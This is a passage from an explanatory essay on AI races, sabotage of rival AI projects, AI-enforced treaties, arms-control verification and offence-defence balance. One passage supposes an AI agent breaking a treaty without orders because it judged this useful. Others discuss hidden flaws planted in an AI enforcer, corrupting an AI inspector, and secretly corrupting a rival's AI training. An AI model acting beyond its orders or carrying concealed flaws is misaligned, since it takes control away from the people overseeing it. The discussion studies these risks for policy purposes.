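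China has an advantage in the number of companies working on AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many companies, the failure of one is less likely to make China fall behind. But the available chips could also be divided among more projects, which would hurt China if success depended on one very large computer.

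An eight-month lag matters little at today's growth rates. If both economies doubled every year, the leader would be about 60% larger, and if they doubled every month, it would be 256 times as large. The current gap could therefore become decisive only if AI made the whole economy grow far faster and China remained eight months behind.

### Stopping the leader by force

A poorer state may still be too dangerous to dominate. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of world output could have considerable influence over one with the other 95%. North Korea has far more influence than its economy alone would give it, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. To remove this protection, a leading state would have to find a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, and might have to do so before its rivals found a way to stop it.

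Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to attack a state's AI project before it achieves superintelligence. A state that sees a competitor getting close has reason to fear that the competitor will either control the system and dominate everyone, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The threatened state could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the system's training, attack the power supply or cooling of the competitor's data centres, and finally fire missiles at them. In the resulting stand-off, each state refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

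The leader would find it hard to protect its project. Building the data centres underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage them. Katzke and Futerman add that keeping the research secret would give rivals more reason to attack, while failing to do so would let them steal it and keep up. They also think the project would be hard to hide, because outsiders could watch its energy use, its suppliers and the movements of its researchers.

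History gives only partial support for expecting an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, but it did not conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb. States have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iran's enrichment plant. But Iraq and Iran, unlike China and the United States today, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rivals might still sabotage each other, since sabotage would be less risky than bombing.

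Sabotage works best against a project that is easy to recognise and concentrated in a few places. If developers learn to train powerful systems with far fewer chips, they could spread the work across many ordinary data centres. A state that slowly outgrew the others through investment and trade would also give them no obvious moment to strike. Forethought stresses that a state could outgrow the others this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Katzke and Futerman expect gradual progress to leave rivals enough time to copy or intervene, but those rivals might keep buying the leader's products and profiting from the trade until it was too late to do either.

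A stand-off maintained by sabotage would also need to last a long time. If a bid for dominance had a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success within fifty years would be 64%. Hendrycks and colleagues see the stand-off as a period in which states can arrange inspections, and don't intend it to last for decades. While it lasted, it would preserve several competing powers, but it would also delay new technology that might otherwise shift power between them, so their rivalry could produce less change than it does now.

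### Competition inside the winner

If one state outgrew all the others, the others might survive but be unable to threaten it. They could keep their own rulers and religions for as long as the dominant state allowed. The dominant state would have no rival pressing it to change, and MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, that a dictator in charge of it would not even need to hear opposing arguments. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect at length or give up power, so dominance alone wouldn't settle the future, but thinks entrenchment is more likely once one person could achieve it.

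People might still compete for control of the winning state. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system powerful enough to overwhelm foreign armies would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. A company director, a project leader or a few security officials might be able to take over the government. This struggle for control could start before the state had beaten its foreign rivals, and the result might matter more to the future than which country won.

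A company might even try to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI that acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots. If these doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital elsewhere. Forethought doesn't rule this out but thinks it unlikely, since the company would need extraordinarily fast machines and a government that didn't intervene.

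Members of a coalition could also do to each other what they had done to outsiders. Forethought describes a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other forty-nine. Then twenty-six of the fifty-one could do the same. If a bare majority broke away each time, the coalition would be down to two people after seven rounds. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. A shared ideology or a binding promise might hold it together, though the alliance that defeated Germany in 1945 split into two hostile blocs within a few years.

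If a single state won the competition with all the others, it could end that competition altogether, because a government with full internal control could stop any faction from breaking away. If an alliance won, each member would control only its own territory. Unless the members merged or gave up their separate armies, they could still threaten one another, and the pressure to change would continue among fewer states.

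## Could rival states bind themselves to a permanent peace?

Even if no state outgrows the others, several powers might end their rivalry by agreement. Karnofsky imagines that they foresee the danger of one of them winning the race to advanced AI, so they divide up the galaxy and commit never to encroach on each other's territory. A state that later became much stronger could break a mere promise, so the powers would need some way to make the commitment binding.

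### What has kept treaties in force

In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the world outside Europe between them. Under the Treaty of Tordesillas, newly found lands west of a line 370 leagues beyond the Cape Verde Islands went to Spain, and those to the east went to Portugal. The pope endorsed the treaty in 1506, but the main enforcement was each kingdom's ability to attack the other's ships and colonies. The treaty didn't settle who owned the Spice Islands, on the far side of the globe. In 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim.

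The treaty did not restrain the powers it left out. King Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world, and French, English and Dutch expeditions took land on both sides of the line. Portuguese settlers in Brazil also moved far west of it, and in 1750 the two crowns agreed to abandon the line. An agreement to divide space could fail in the same way if a colony or company outside it later became strong.

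The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited weapons instead of dividing territory. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed at Washington in 1922 to cap their battleship fleets. Japan asked for 70% of the British and American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read its instructions to its delegates and knew it would settle for less. It accepted 60%. A further treaty in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships.

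No inspectors enforced these limits. Each navy watched the others' budgets and shipyards, and could start building again if a rival cheated. Some cheating went unnoticed for years. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, but the British found out only when it put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The system ended because Japan withdrew openly, not because of secret violations. Japan's government came to see the ratio as an obstacle to its plans in Asia, gave the required two years' notice in 1934, and was free to build what it liked from 1937. The treaties had worked while the parties thought an arms race would leave them worse off, but nothing in them could stop a party that changed its mind from leaving.

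The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is still in force. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and three of the claims overlapped. The treaty left every claim as it was, banned military bases, and let the main parties inspect each other's stations at any time. These inspections make a hidden base hard to keep, but governments have also had little reason to break the treaty, because Antarctica has few people and a terrible climate, and nobody has yet found a way to make much money from its minerals.

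The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and forbids states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. It has no enforcement agency. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a system designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit, and the United States accepted that the tests broke no rule. The ban on claiming territory has survived mostly because nobody has been able to settle beyond Earth. An American law of 2015 already lets companies own what they mine in space, and Karnofsky's division of the galaxy would require states to replace the ban.

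Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, think states should add to the space treaty before the competition starts. Nearly all of the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth, so a society that could reach them might soon dwarf one that couldn't, and could then easily coerce it. A state could therefore lose much more by keeping its word in space than in Antarctica, where it loses very little.

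Agreements sometimes hold without a central authority when a lot is at stake for the people involved. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot a day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. But cheating was easy to detect, because the fisher whose turn it was would find the cheat in his spot, and a day's extra fish didn't give the cheat power over the rest of the village. A state that broke a peace agreement might be harder to catch, and might gain enough to conquer its rivals.

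### How an AI might enforce a treaty

Several writers think AI could give states a kind of promise that they have never been able to make. The idea has four steps:

1. The states agree on terms, such as borders and a ban on attack.
2. They build AI systems whose goal is to uphold those terms.
3. Each state checks that the systems really have this goal.
4. The states give the systems enough power to stop anyone from breaking the terms.

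After that, the treaty would no longer depend on anyone's good faith. If one state became ten times as strong as it was at the signing, its new rulers might want to break the treaty, but the AI systems would still act to uphold it.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that rivals could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between their interests, and arm them. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes a version without a separate army, in which two countries would design all their own military and police AIs to obey a treaty between them and refuse any order to invade. Both sides might want this to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict. Bostrom and Shulman call AI systems that enforce agreements *treaty bots*, and think that for many purposes these would have to be at least as intelligent as people.

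*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, develops a more limited idea, in which an AI agent would follow its government's instructions unless they breached a particular treaty. Agents without this constraint could make existing treaties harder to keep. An agent loyal only to its government might break a treaty without orders because it judged this useful, and other states couldn't tell whether the government had ordered it. The risk of leaks and prosecution also discourages officials from breaking the law now, but AI agents don't leak to newspapers or fear prosecution.

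States could make their promises binding more cheaply by putting up deposits. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining a climate treaty should pay a large sum into escrow and lose it if they break the rules, and suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. A state that would gain 30 by attacking but forfeit 40 should keep the peace. However, a state that expected to conquer everyone else could afford to lose any deposit, and might recover the money by capturing whoever held it. Deposits could therefore work better against small breaches than against a bid for total victory.

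### Agreeing on terms

Treaty bots could enforce a deal, but states would first have to agree on its terms. Bostrom and Shulman are less confident that AI would help states reach agreements than that it would help enforce them. If two governments each expected to win a war, both would still demand most of the territory. Better forecasts might bring their expectations closer together, but some negotiators would still make threats to win concessions.

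The terms would also have to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The Soviet orbital weapon was a modest example of new technology getting around old wording. An AI enforcer could interpret the purpose of a rule instead of its exact text, but its makers might disagree about that purpose. If one state built solar collectors in space that slowly dimmed its neighbour's sunlight, the two governments could disagree about whether this was industry or an act of war. The enforcer's decision would be very hard to overrule.

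Technology that lets states make binding promises is also dangerous, because a state could use it to bind itself to a threat. For example, a ruler could build a machine that nobody can switch off and that will destroy a shared resource unless the neighbours pay tribute. The neighbours may have to pay, or build a machine of their own that prevents them from ever giving in to threats. If both machines work as designed, no tribute is paid and the first machine destroys the resource. Leskelä stresses in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the option to bind oneself credibly fundamentally changes bargaining. States would be safest if they agreed to ban binding threats before anyone could make them.

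### Checking for hidden flaws

Even after agreeing on terms, rival states would need to build an enforcer that all of them trust. Each would have a strong motive to build in a hidden flaw that makes the enforcer fail to act when that state breaks the agreement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could build the system together and keep it simple enough for both to understand. This fails if one side can hide something that the other can't find. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the system and the more skilled side could inspect it. That protects the less skilled side, but only if it can build a good enough enforcer.

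The Underhanded C Contest (2015), a programming competition, showed how small a hidden flaw in software for verifying disarmament can be. In its scenario, two countries had agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Inspectors from each would first measure the other's warheads to confirm that they contained material such as plutonium. Since a detailed measurement might reveal how the weapon worked, a computer would compare it with a reference and show the inspectors only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison program that looked honest but let a country pass off fakes as real warheads.

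Linus Åkesson, a Swedish programmer, won with a program of 66 lines. Åkesson (2016) explains in *Faking Fissile Material* that a good entry also had to let its author pass off the flaw as an innocent mistake. The trick, according to a description that Assadi quotes, was to change how many bytes of data the program analysed. An object with very little fissile material could then pass as a warhead. A country that used the program could have taken credit for disarming while keeping its real weapons.

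The contest's partner was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and other catastrophic threats. NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* notes that there were no standards for writing or reviewing such software. Inspectors can gain some confidence in hardware by choosing devices at random, buying parts without revealing their purpose, or taking devices apart, but there was no agreed way to develop software that both sides could trust.

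The problem had already come up in practice. The contest's organiser, quoted by Inverse, said that in the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons found a possible weakness in a system the United States and the Soviet Union had developed to help verify the SALT II arms treaty. Simmons was worried about a leak rather than a fake, because messages meant to confirm how many silos held missiles could have secretly revealed which ones did.

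One response is to make the device so simple that it has almost nowhere to hide anything. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a prototype warhead detector, based on a cheap single-board computer, that uses as few components as possible. The designers meant it as a platform for others to compare methods, and said it was not ready for real inspections. Another option is to write the software in a language that lets people prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Assadi reports researcher Lennart Heim's comment that Åkesson's trick might have failed in such a language, though the two sides could still misread what they had proved.

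Neither approach carries over easily to an AI that has to judge whether a war is about to start. Such an AI can't be simple, and nobody knows how to write "wants to keep this treaty" as a mathematical specification. If it resembles today's AI systems, its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and an engineer learns far less from reading them than from reading 66 lines of code. Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by showing each other their code, as some people expect, because such systems may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. MacAskill's proposal similarly depends on future advances in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside AI systems.

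Inspectors could check a robot army for secret orders more easily if every robot was supposed to run a copy of the same program. Suppose a state has 10,000 combat robots, 50 of which secretly have different orders. Inspectors who thoroughly examined 100 robots at random would miss all 50 about 60% of the time. With a shared program, they could examine it once and have a computer compare all 10,000 copies with it. They would still have to make sure that the comparison wasn't rigged and that the state hadn't left some robots off the list.

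Rivals could reduce the risk from a hidden flaw by each building its own enforcer and requiring both to approve any use of force. A flaw in one would then not be enough to start a war, but it might paralyse the defence, since a treacherous enforcer could block a response to an attack. Letting either enforcer act alone would avoid this problem, but then one flawed system could start a war.

### Giving the enforcer power

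A separate treaty force has to be strong enough to deter an attack. Suppose two states each have forces of strength 100, and a treaty force of strength 30 will join whichever is attacked. An attacker then faces a combined strength of 130, which should discourage it. But if the attacker's strength grows 3% a year while the other state and the treaty force grow 2%, the attacker will match their combined strength in about 27 years. To prevent this, the treaty would have to make the force grow along with the strongest member, and that member would have to pay for an army meant to stop it from attacking.

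The force could overpower either state alone if its strength were more than 100, and both together if it were more than 200. It would then be close to a world government, and nobody could change its goals if its makers had got them wrong. Rivals who already find it hard to check a small force would be even more reluctant to give one this much power.

MacAskill's version avoids the separate army, but each state would then depend completely on all the other's machines being programmed to obey the treaty. A state with a hidden factory could build soldiers without that programming and attack a neighbour that had kept its word. And if both armies used the same treaty software, a hacker who found one flaw might be able to disable both.

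Enforcement across a galaxy would also be slow. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide, so a distant government might not learn of an invasion for tens of thousands of years. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that settlers who started with the same values could carry identical rules for resolving any differences when they met again. Rivals could copy this by sending the same treaty system with every expedition, so that an enforcer was already there when a dispute began, but this would work only if no expedition left without one.

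### Verifying agreements about AI

Researchers have done more work on how to check that states are limiting AI development than on whether an AI would keep a peace treaty. The first problem is easier because training a very capable model has so far needed thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories.

*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs, and restrict some research. Inspectors could count chips relatively easily, but they may find it hard to tell dangerous research from harmless research because both can involve the same people and equipment. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers possible wording for such an agreement,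 much of it taken from earlier treaties. The draft is intended as an illustration and was written by people who say they are not experts in international law.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate devices that monitor chips from outside, and programmes to encourage whistleblowers. If each had only an even chance of catching a violation, and all six were fully independent, a cheat would escape them all about 1.6% of the time. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies. Whistleblower programmes would also fail against a government with full internal control, because its staff would never want to report violations.

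Inspections are also difficult because they could expose the military and commercial secrets in a state's AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that similar worries have prevented arms control agreements, and suggests that agents which refuse forbidden orders might need less intrusive monitoring. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using an AI inspector that reads everything, reports only whether it found a violation, and then deletes its memory of the inspection. Such an inspector would be a far more powerful version of the yes-or-no computer in the programming contest, and a clever opponent could try to corrupt it in the same way.

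Diplomacy is still far from producing a binding treaty. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no inspections to confirm it. In late 2026 the two governments were still discussing general principles for AI, and neither had agreed to let the other examine its military systems. This suggests that the technology to win an AI race may arrive before the technology to enforce an agreement to end it. It isn't evidence that a binding treaty is impossible, since nobody could yet build the AI to enforce one.

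### Whether wealth would make peace easier

States might be more willing to accept a settlement if they were very rich. Assadi quotes an argument from Ben Garfinkel's *Growth and Civil War* (2023) that prosperity makes a neighbour a more valuable target but also makes a potential attacker care less about each extra dollar. Garfinkel uses empirical evidence to argue that people's desire for more wealth falls quickly enough as they get richer for the second effect to outweigh the first.

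Suppose two equally rich rulers are deciding whether to fight. The winner would take the loser's wealth, and the loser would die. Each doubling of wealth above bare subsistence adds the same amount to a ruler's satisfaction, and death is as bad as living at bare subsistence. A ruler with twice the subsistence level has one doubling to lose and one to gain, so fighting is worth the risk if the chance of victory is at least 1 in 2. A ruler with 1,024 times the subsistence level has ten doublings to lose and one to gain, so the chance would have to be at least 10 in 11.

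| Wealth, as a multiple of bare subsistence | Chance of victory needed if each doubling adds equally | Chance needed if each dollar adds equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | about 50% or less |
| 16 | 80% | about 50% |
| 1,024 | 91% | 50% |
| About 1 million | 95% | 50% |

The last column describes a ruler who always wants more. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with temples, or with copies of himself, may value the billionth star as much as the first. Prosperity doesn't make war less appealing to such a ruler. Assadi points out that additional resources quickly add less satisfaction for people today, but future rulers might be different. Even people who want nothing more for themselves could have unlimited uses for resources, as someone with a comfortable house may still want to build hospitals.

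A ruler might instead care about status. If two rulers both want to be the richest in the world, no division of the galaxy can satisfy both, and making each a thousand times richer would leave one of them as disappointed as before. They might settle for being first at different things, but that compromise wouldn't satisfy a ruler who wants to be obeyed by everyone.

Even rulers with unlimited ambition can have reason to avoid war. War destroys resources, so two rulers who value each extra dollar as much as the last can both gain from a peaceful division. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that rulers who care about the distant future as much as the present would have a strong reason to make sacrifices for long-term stability, because most of what they want is in the future. But their peace would depend on careful calculation of the odds, and they would have less room for error than rulers who were content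 with what they had.

Caplan gives another reason to expect rich societies to be peaceful. In a 2007 Econlib post, he argues that "wealth makes men cowards", since richer countries are less violent and even a few military deaths turn their voters against a war. He thinks the effect may take a generation or two to appear. This effect would do little to restrain a ruler with machine soldiers and no voters. Bostrom and Shulman warn that peace could become harder to keep if governments could reliably stop their people from revolting against a war.

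They also point out that war might destroy much less in a digital economy. Bombing a city ruins the factories an invader wants, but an attacker who hacked a country's computers could replace the digital workers and keep the machines running. If war does less damage, there are fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

Prosperity did not prevent war in 1914. In *Big War Remains Possible*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes an account that says Europe had by then enjoyed a long peace and rapid progress, and that its leaders could scarcely believe a general war was possible. Those societies were poor by today's standards, so the war doesn't refute Garfinkel, but it is a good reason for states to want a binding treaty even if all of them feel satisfied.

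### Peace and change

A treaty that only banned attacks would remove the outside pressure on each government, which could then freeze its own society. The galaxy might contain a hundred different societies, none of which ever changed. That would be more varied than a world empire, but it would still be lock-in under Karnofsky's definition.

Karnofsky writes that *true dynamism*, in which societies remain free and important events stay unpredictable, might need deliberate measures to "enforce some level of diversity and even randomness". He doesn't say what the measures would be.

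A peace treaty could guarantee everyone the right to leave for another society, which would make it harder for a ruler to keep a population that wanted something else. It could forbid governments to reset their citizens' minds or to design children who were certain to approve of the regime. It could also reserve some territory for new societies, perhaps allocated by lot, so that the founding powers didn't own everything forever. Bostrom and Shulman recommend avoiding early choices that would remove people's will to reverse them, and the treaty could ban such choices.

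AI-enforced treaties also wouldn't have to last indefinitely, as MacAskill notes. If states had to renew a treaty every fifty years, and had a 95% chance of agreeing each time, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting a thousand years. Renewals would let later generations correct mistakes, but each one would also give the strongest state a chance to demand better terms or go back to threatening its neighbours.

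Enforcing any of these rights would mean interfering inside each society. To protect the right to leave, an enforcer would have to know whether people are free to go and be able to let them out if they aren't, whereas guarding borders only requires watching for fleets. A ruler subject to such an enforcer would no longer have full internal control. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copied minds could be equally committed to enforcing minority rights or tyrannical rule, so states could use the technology to enforce whichever treaty they chose.

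Rulers who already had full internal control would have an obvious reason to choose the treaty that only banned attacks, since it would protect them from each other and from any need to change. Governments that still had to answer to their people, or feared what their own successors might do, would have more reason to protect freedom inside every society. A peace that allowed change would therefore be much more likely if states negotiated it before any of them gained full control at home.

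## Could defence become so easy that rivals stop mattering?

A state can be safe from conquest without beating its rivals or making peace with them if breaking through its defences would take more resources than any attacker has. If every state had such defences, many hostile governments could coexist, each free to keep its society exactly as it was. Strong defence wouldn't by itself stop societies from changing, since open societies would be safe too, but a government that prevented change would no longer risk being conquered as a result.

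Defenders have had large advantages before, but MacAskill notes in his Forethought essay that new weapons eventually overcame castles and trenches. Constantinople's land walls kept attackers out for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon broke through them in 1453. To end rivalry for good, defence would have to keep its advantage until technological maturity and still have it then, when nobody could invent better weapons.

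### What an attack costs

The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978. As Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Jervis considered both how much each side gets for its money and how much a state gains by moving first. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), consider only cost. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

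Suppose a small state produces 100 units a year and spends 5% of that on defence, while a rival with ten times the output spends 5% on attack. The small state then spends 5 units and the rival spends 50. If an attacker must outspend a defender 3 to 1 to win, the rival needs 15 units and wins easily. If the ratio is 20 to 1, the rival needs 100 units and fails.

With a 20 to 1 advantage in defence, the small state could hold off the rival's 50 with forces worth just over 2.5. It could therefore lose almost half its output to control and stay safe by spending 5% of the rest on defence. If it spent a larger share on defence, it could lose even more to control.

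| Attacker must outspend defender by | Defence needed against an attack of 50 | Most output the state can lose to control if it spends 5% on defence | If it spends 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 to 1 | 16.7 | It loses the war anyway | 17% |
| 10 to 1 | 5 | None | 75% |
| 20 to 1 | 2.5 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 97.5% |

Hanson's argument that control puts a state at too great a disadvantage barely applies to a state with defences like those in the bottom row. But the table holds the rival at ten times the state's size. If control slows the state's growth from 3% to 2% while the rival keeps growing at 3%, raising the size advantage the rival needs from tenfold to a hundredfold protects the state for only another 236 years.

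Real offence-defence ratios are hard to measure. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reports that critics think the ratio cannot be measured at all, while some researchers prefer more concrete figures, such as how many attackers die for each defender. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only technology or to include factors such as geography and diplomacy. Blagden points out that wars are a biased sample, because each one happened when at least one side thought attacking was worth the gamble, and wars that strong defences prevented leave no casualties to count.

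Rulers also misjudge the balance between attack and defence. European powers failed to foresee the slow, grinding warfare of the First World War, and historians often say this was because they underestimated how much machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders. If defence really is strong, a mistaken attack fails and the defender survives. Overestimating defence is more dangerous for a frozen state, which might trust its defences and let its economy decline until it can no longer afford to rearm.

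Moderately strong defences might not help much. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small forces are then enough to deter an attack. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and small. They do worst in between, where deterrence takes large forces and the wars that still happen are large. A frozen state in that position would have to pay for a large army as well as control at home.

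### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that if $3 million of attacking forces can just overcome $1 million of defences, an attacker may need more or less than $6 million to overcome $2 million. A wall along half a border does little good, because an attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. In 1940 German forces invaded France through Belgium, where France had not extended its fortified Maginot Line, partly because of the cost.

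In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. In their main example, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through at a point, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of troops there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates them.

If both sides have two units, the defender has 0.2 units at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If both sides have four units, only 0.8 gets through. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 at each point and nothing gets through. Adding troops to both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

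Searching harder for software flaws also helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a system contains ten unknown flaws, each side finds some at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, but only 0.9 if each finds nine. AI tools that find flaws faster have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they should eventually help defenders, provided that new software doesn't add flaws faster than defenders can find them.

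Missile defence probably won't become that easy, because interceptors get in each other's way if a defender launches too many. If every incoming missile faces two interceptors, each with a 90% chance of hitting it, about 1% get through. Building up both sides equally therefore helps the attacker, since one missile out of 100 gets through, but ten out of 1,000 do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think a large enough swarm of defensive drones might fill the air around a target, since drones can hover and coordinate. The war in Ukraine suggests that whether drones help the defender depends on what the attacker is trying to do. Near the front, cheap drones spotted and struck troops and vehicles crossing open ground, which made it very dangerous for either army to mass its forces for a breakthrough. But in June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them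 to destroy bombers at airfields as far away as Siberia.

Drones have made it harder to take territory and easier to destroy things far behind the front. A state that nobody can conquer might still pay tribute to avoid such destruction. Rivals would stop mattering only if defences could stop bombardment as well as invasion.

### The Andaman Islands

The farmers who displaced foragers on the continents could not reach some remote islands until they had better ships. Assadi suggests that the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may be an example. Distance protected the islanders, who had only simple weapons, as effectively as a very strong defence would have.

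This protection ended when a much stronger society could reach the islands and had a reason to go there. Britain established a lasting penal colony in 1858. The Great Andamanese population fell from thousands to a few dozen, largely because of disease.

The people of North Sentinel Island still live apart and attack visitors, but their arrows could not stop a modern navy. India forbids outsiders to approach, so the islanders' way of life now depends on the restraint of a far stronger state. Even they use outside materials, making weapons from iron salvaged from shipwrecks.

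### North Korea

Assadi puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth of South Korea's, while South Korea's central bank has estimated that it is closer to a sixtieth. If the bank's figure is right, and the North spends a quarter of its output on its forces while the South spends 2.5%, the South would outspend the North six to one, even without American help.

Nobody has invaded North Korea since the Korean War ended in 1953, partly because its artillery could do terrible damage to Seoul. It has also tested nuclear weapons since 2006. Jooheon Kim (2026) reports in *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival* that the American Secretary of State thinks the country's leader wants them to keep his regime in power rather than to expand.

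The same family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but life for the rest of the population has changed more, and much of the pressure came from abroad. The loss of Soviet support helped cause a famine in the 1990s, and many people survived by trading in informal markets. They sold Chinese goods, along with foreign films and music smuggled in on thumb drives.

Kim Jong Un used the Covid-19 pandemic to reverse much of this, according to The Straits Times' *A ‘miraculous transformation’* (2026). His government closed the border with China, ordered guards to shoot people who tried to flee, and dismantled the markets. It also publicly executed people for distributing South Korean music and dramas.

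The United Nations human rights office found in 2025 that North Korea had tightened its control over all aspects of life during the previous decade. New technology had helped make surveillance more pervasive, according to the BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV*. In a briefing recorded by UNOG Newsroom, a UN official said there was credible evidence of executions for distributing foreign media, not just for watching it. The harsh punishments suggest that foreign media was still getting in and that the government feared it.

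Outside pressure has therefore led North Korea to build new missiles and tighten policing to protect itself, but it has not removed the country's rulers or made it more open. Full internal control would have stopped the smuggled films from mattering, but it would not have supplied food or oil.

North Korea still depends on other countries. The Straits Times reports that the country sent Russia weapons and troops for the war in Ukraine and received food, oil and military technology in return. China, its dominant trading partner, then became friendlier to avoid losing influence. O'Carroll (2026) writes in *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties* that by December 2026 Kim had kept strong relations with both powers while greatly speeding up his nuclear programme. Competition among larger states has helped this closed regime survive, because each has a reason to support it.

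### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons protect a state by making victory over it worthless. To rely on them, a state needs some that would survive a surprise attack, so nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks. If even a few warheads survive, it hardly matters how much the attacker spent on its army.

Suppose a state has 100 warheads and a surprise attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five will survive, and the chance that none do is only 0.6%. If the attack is 99% likely to destroy each warhead, the chance that none survive rises to 37%. At 99.9%, the chance that none survive is about 90%, which still leaves the attacker with about a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

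AI might improve an attacker's odds by searching sensor data for hidden submarines and launchers, or by guiding interceptors. The two methods would reinforce each other. An attack that destroyed each warhead with 99% probability, combined with defences that stopped 90% of any surviving warheads, would give the attacker the same 90% chance of escaping retaliation. An AI that broke into a command network might help the attacker even more, because it could disable many warheads at once.

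The defender could respond by building more warheads and decoys, or by using AI to hide its weapons and protect its networks. With 1,000 warheads instead of 100, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would fall from 90% to 37%. No government is publicly known to be able to find all of a major rival's submarines. RAND's *Stability* describes an ongoing project to assess how competition to develop advanced AI affects the risk of crises, including between the United States and China.

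Blagden argues that states keep seeking power despite nuclear deterrence partly because they look for ways to destroy each other's nuclear forces. A nuclear power may be safe from conquest today but can't assume that its weapons will stay hidden, so it has to keep improving them. Nuclear deterrence alone therefore doesn't let a frozen state stop watching its rivals.

Better missile defence could make conquest easier by removing the threat of nuclear retaliation that protects weak states. Assadi points out that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might use its own weapons to conquer the world. If every country could block them, the one with the strongest conventional forces might conquer it instead.

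Nuclear weapons also don't prevent every attack. In 2024 Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region, although Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and Ukraine had none. The Russian government could tolerate the loss without using nuclear weapons because its survival wasn't at stake. Nuclear-armed countries can therefore still lose small amounts of territory, even though they are much less likely to be conquered entirely.

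Deterrence would also have to keep working for a very long time, since even a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up. Such a war might destroy the frozen states that deterrence had protected.

### Defending a star system

Karnofsky suggests that a space settlement might be nearly immune to attack once established, but doesn't explain why. The most obvious reason is distance. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years from the Sun, so a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach it. Each kilogram moving at that speed carries as much energy as about 100,000 tons of TNT. The attacker has to supply that energy and then find a way to slow down, while the defender can draw on a whole star's energy.

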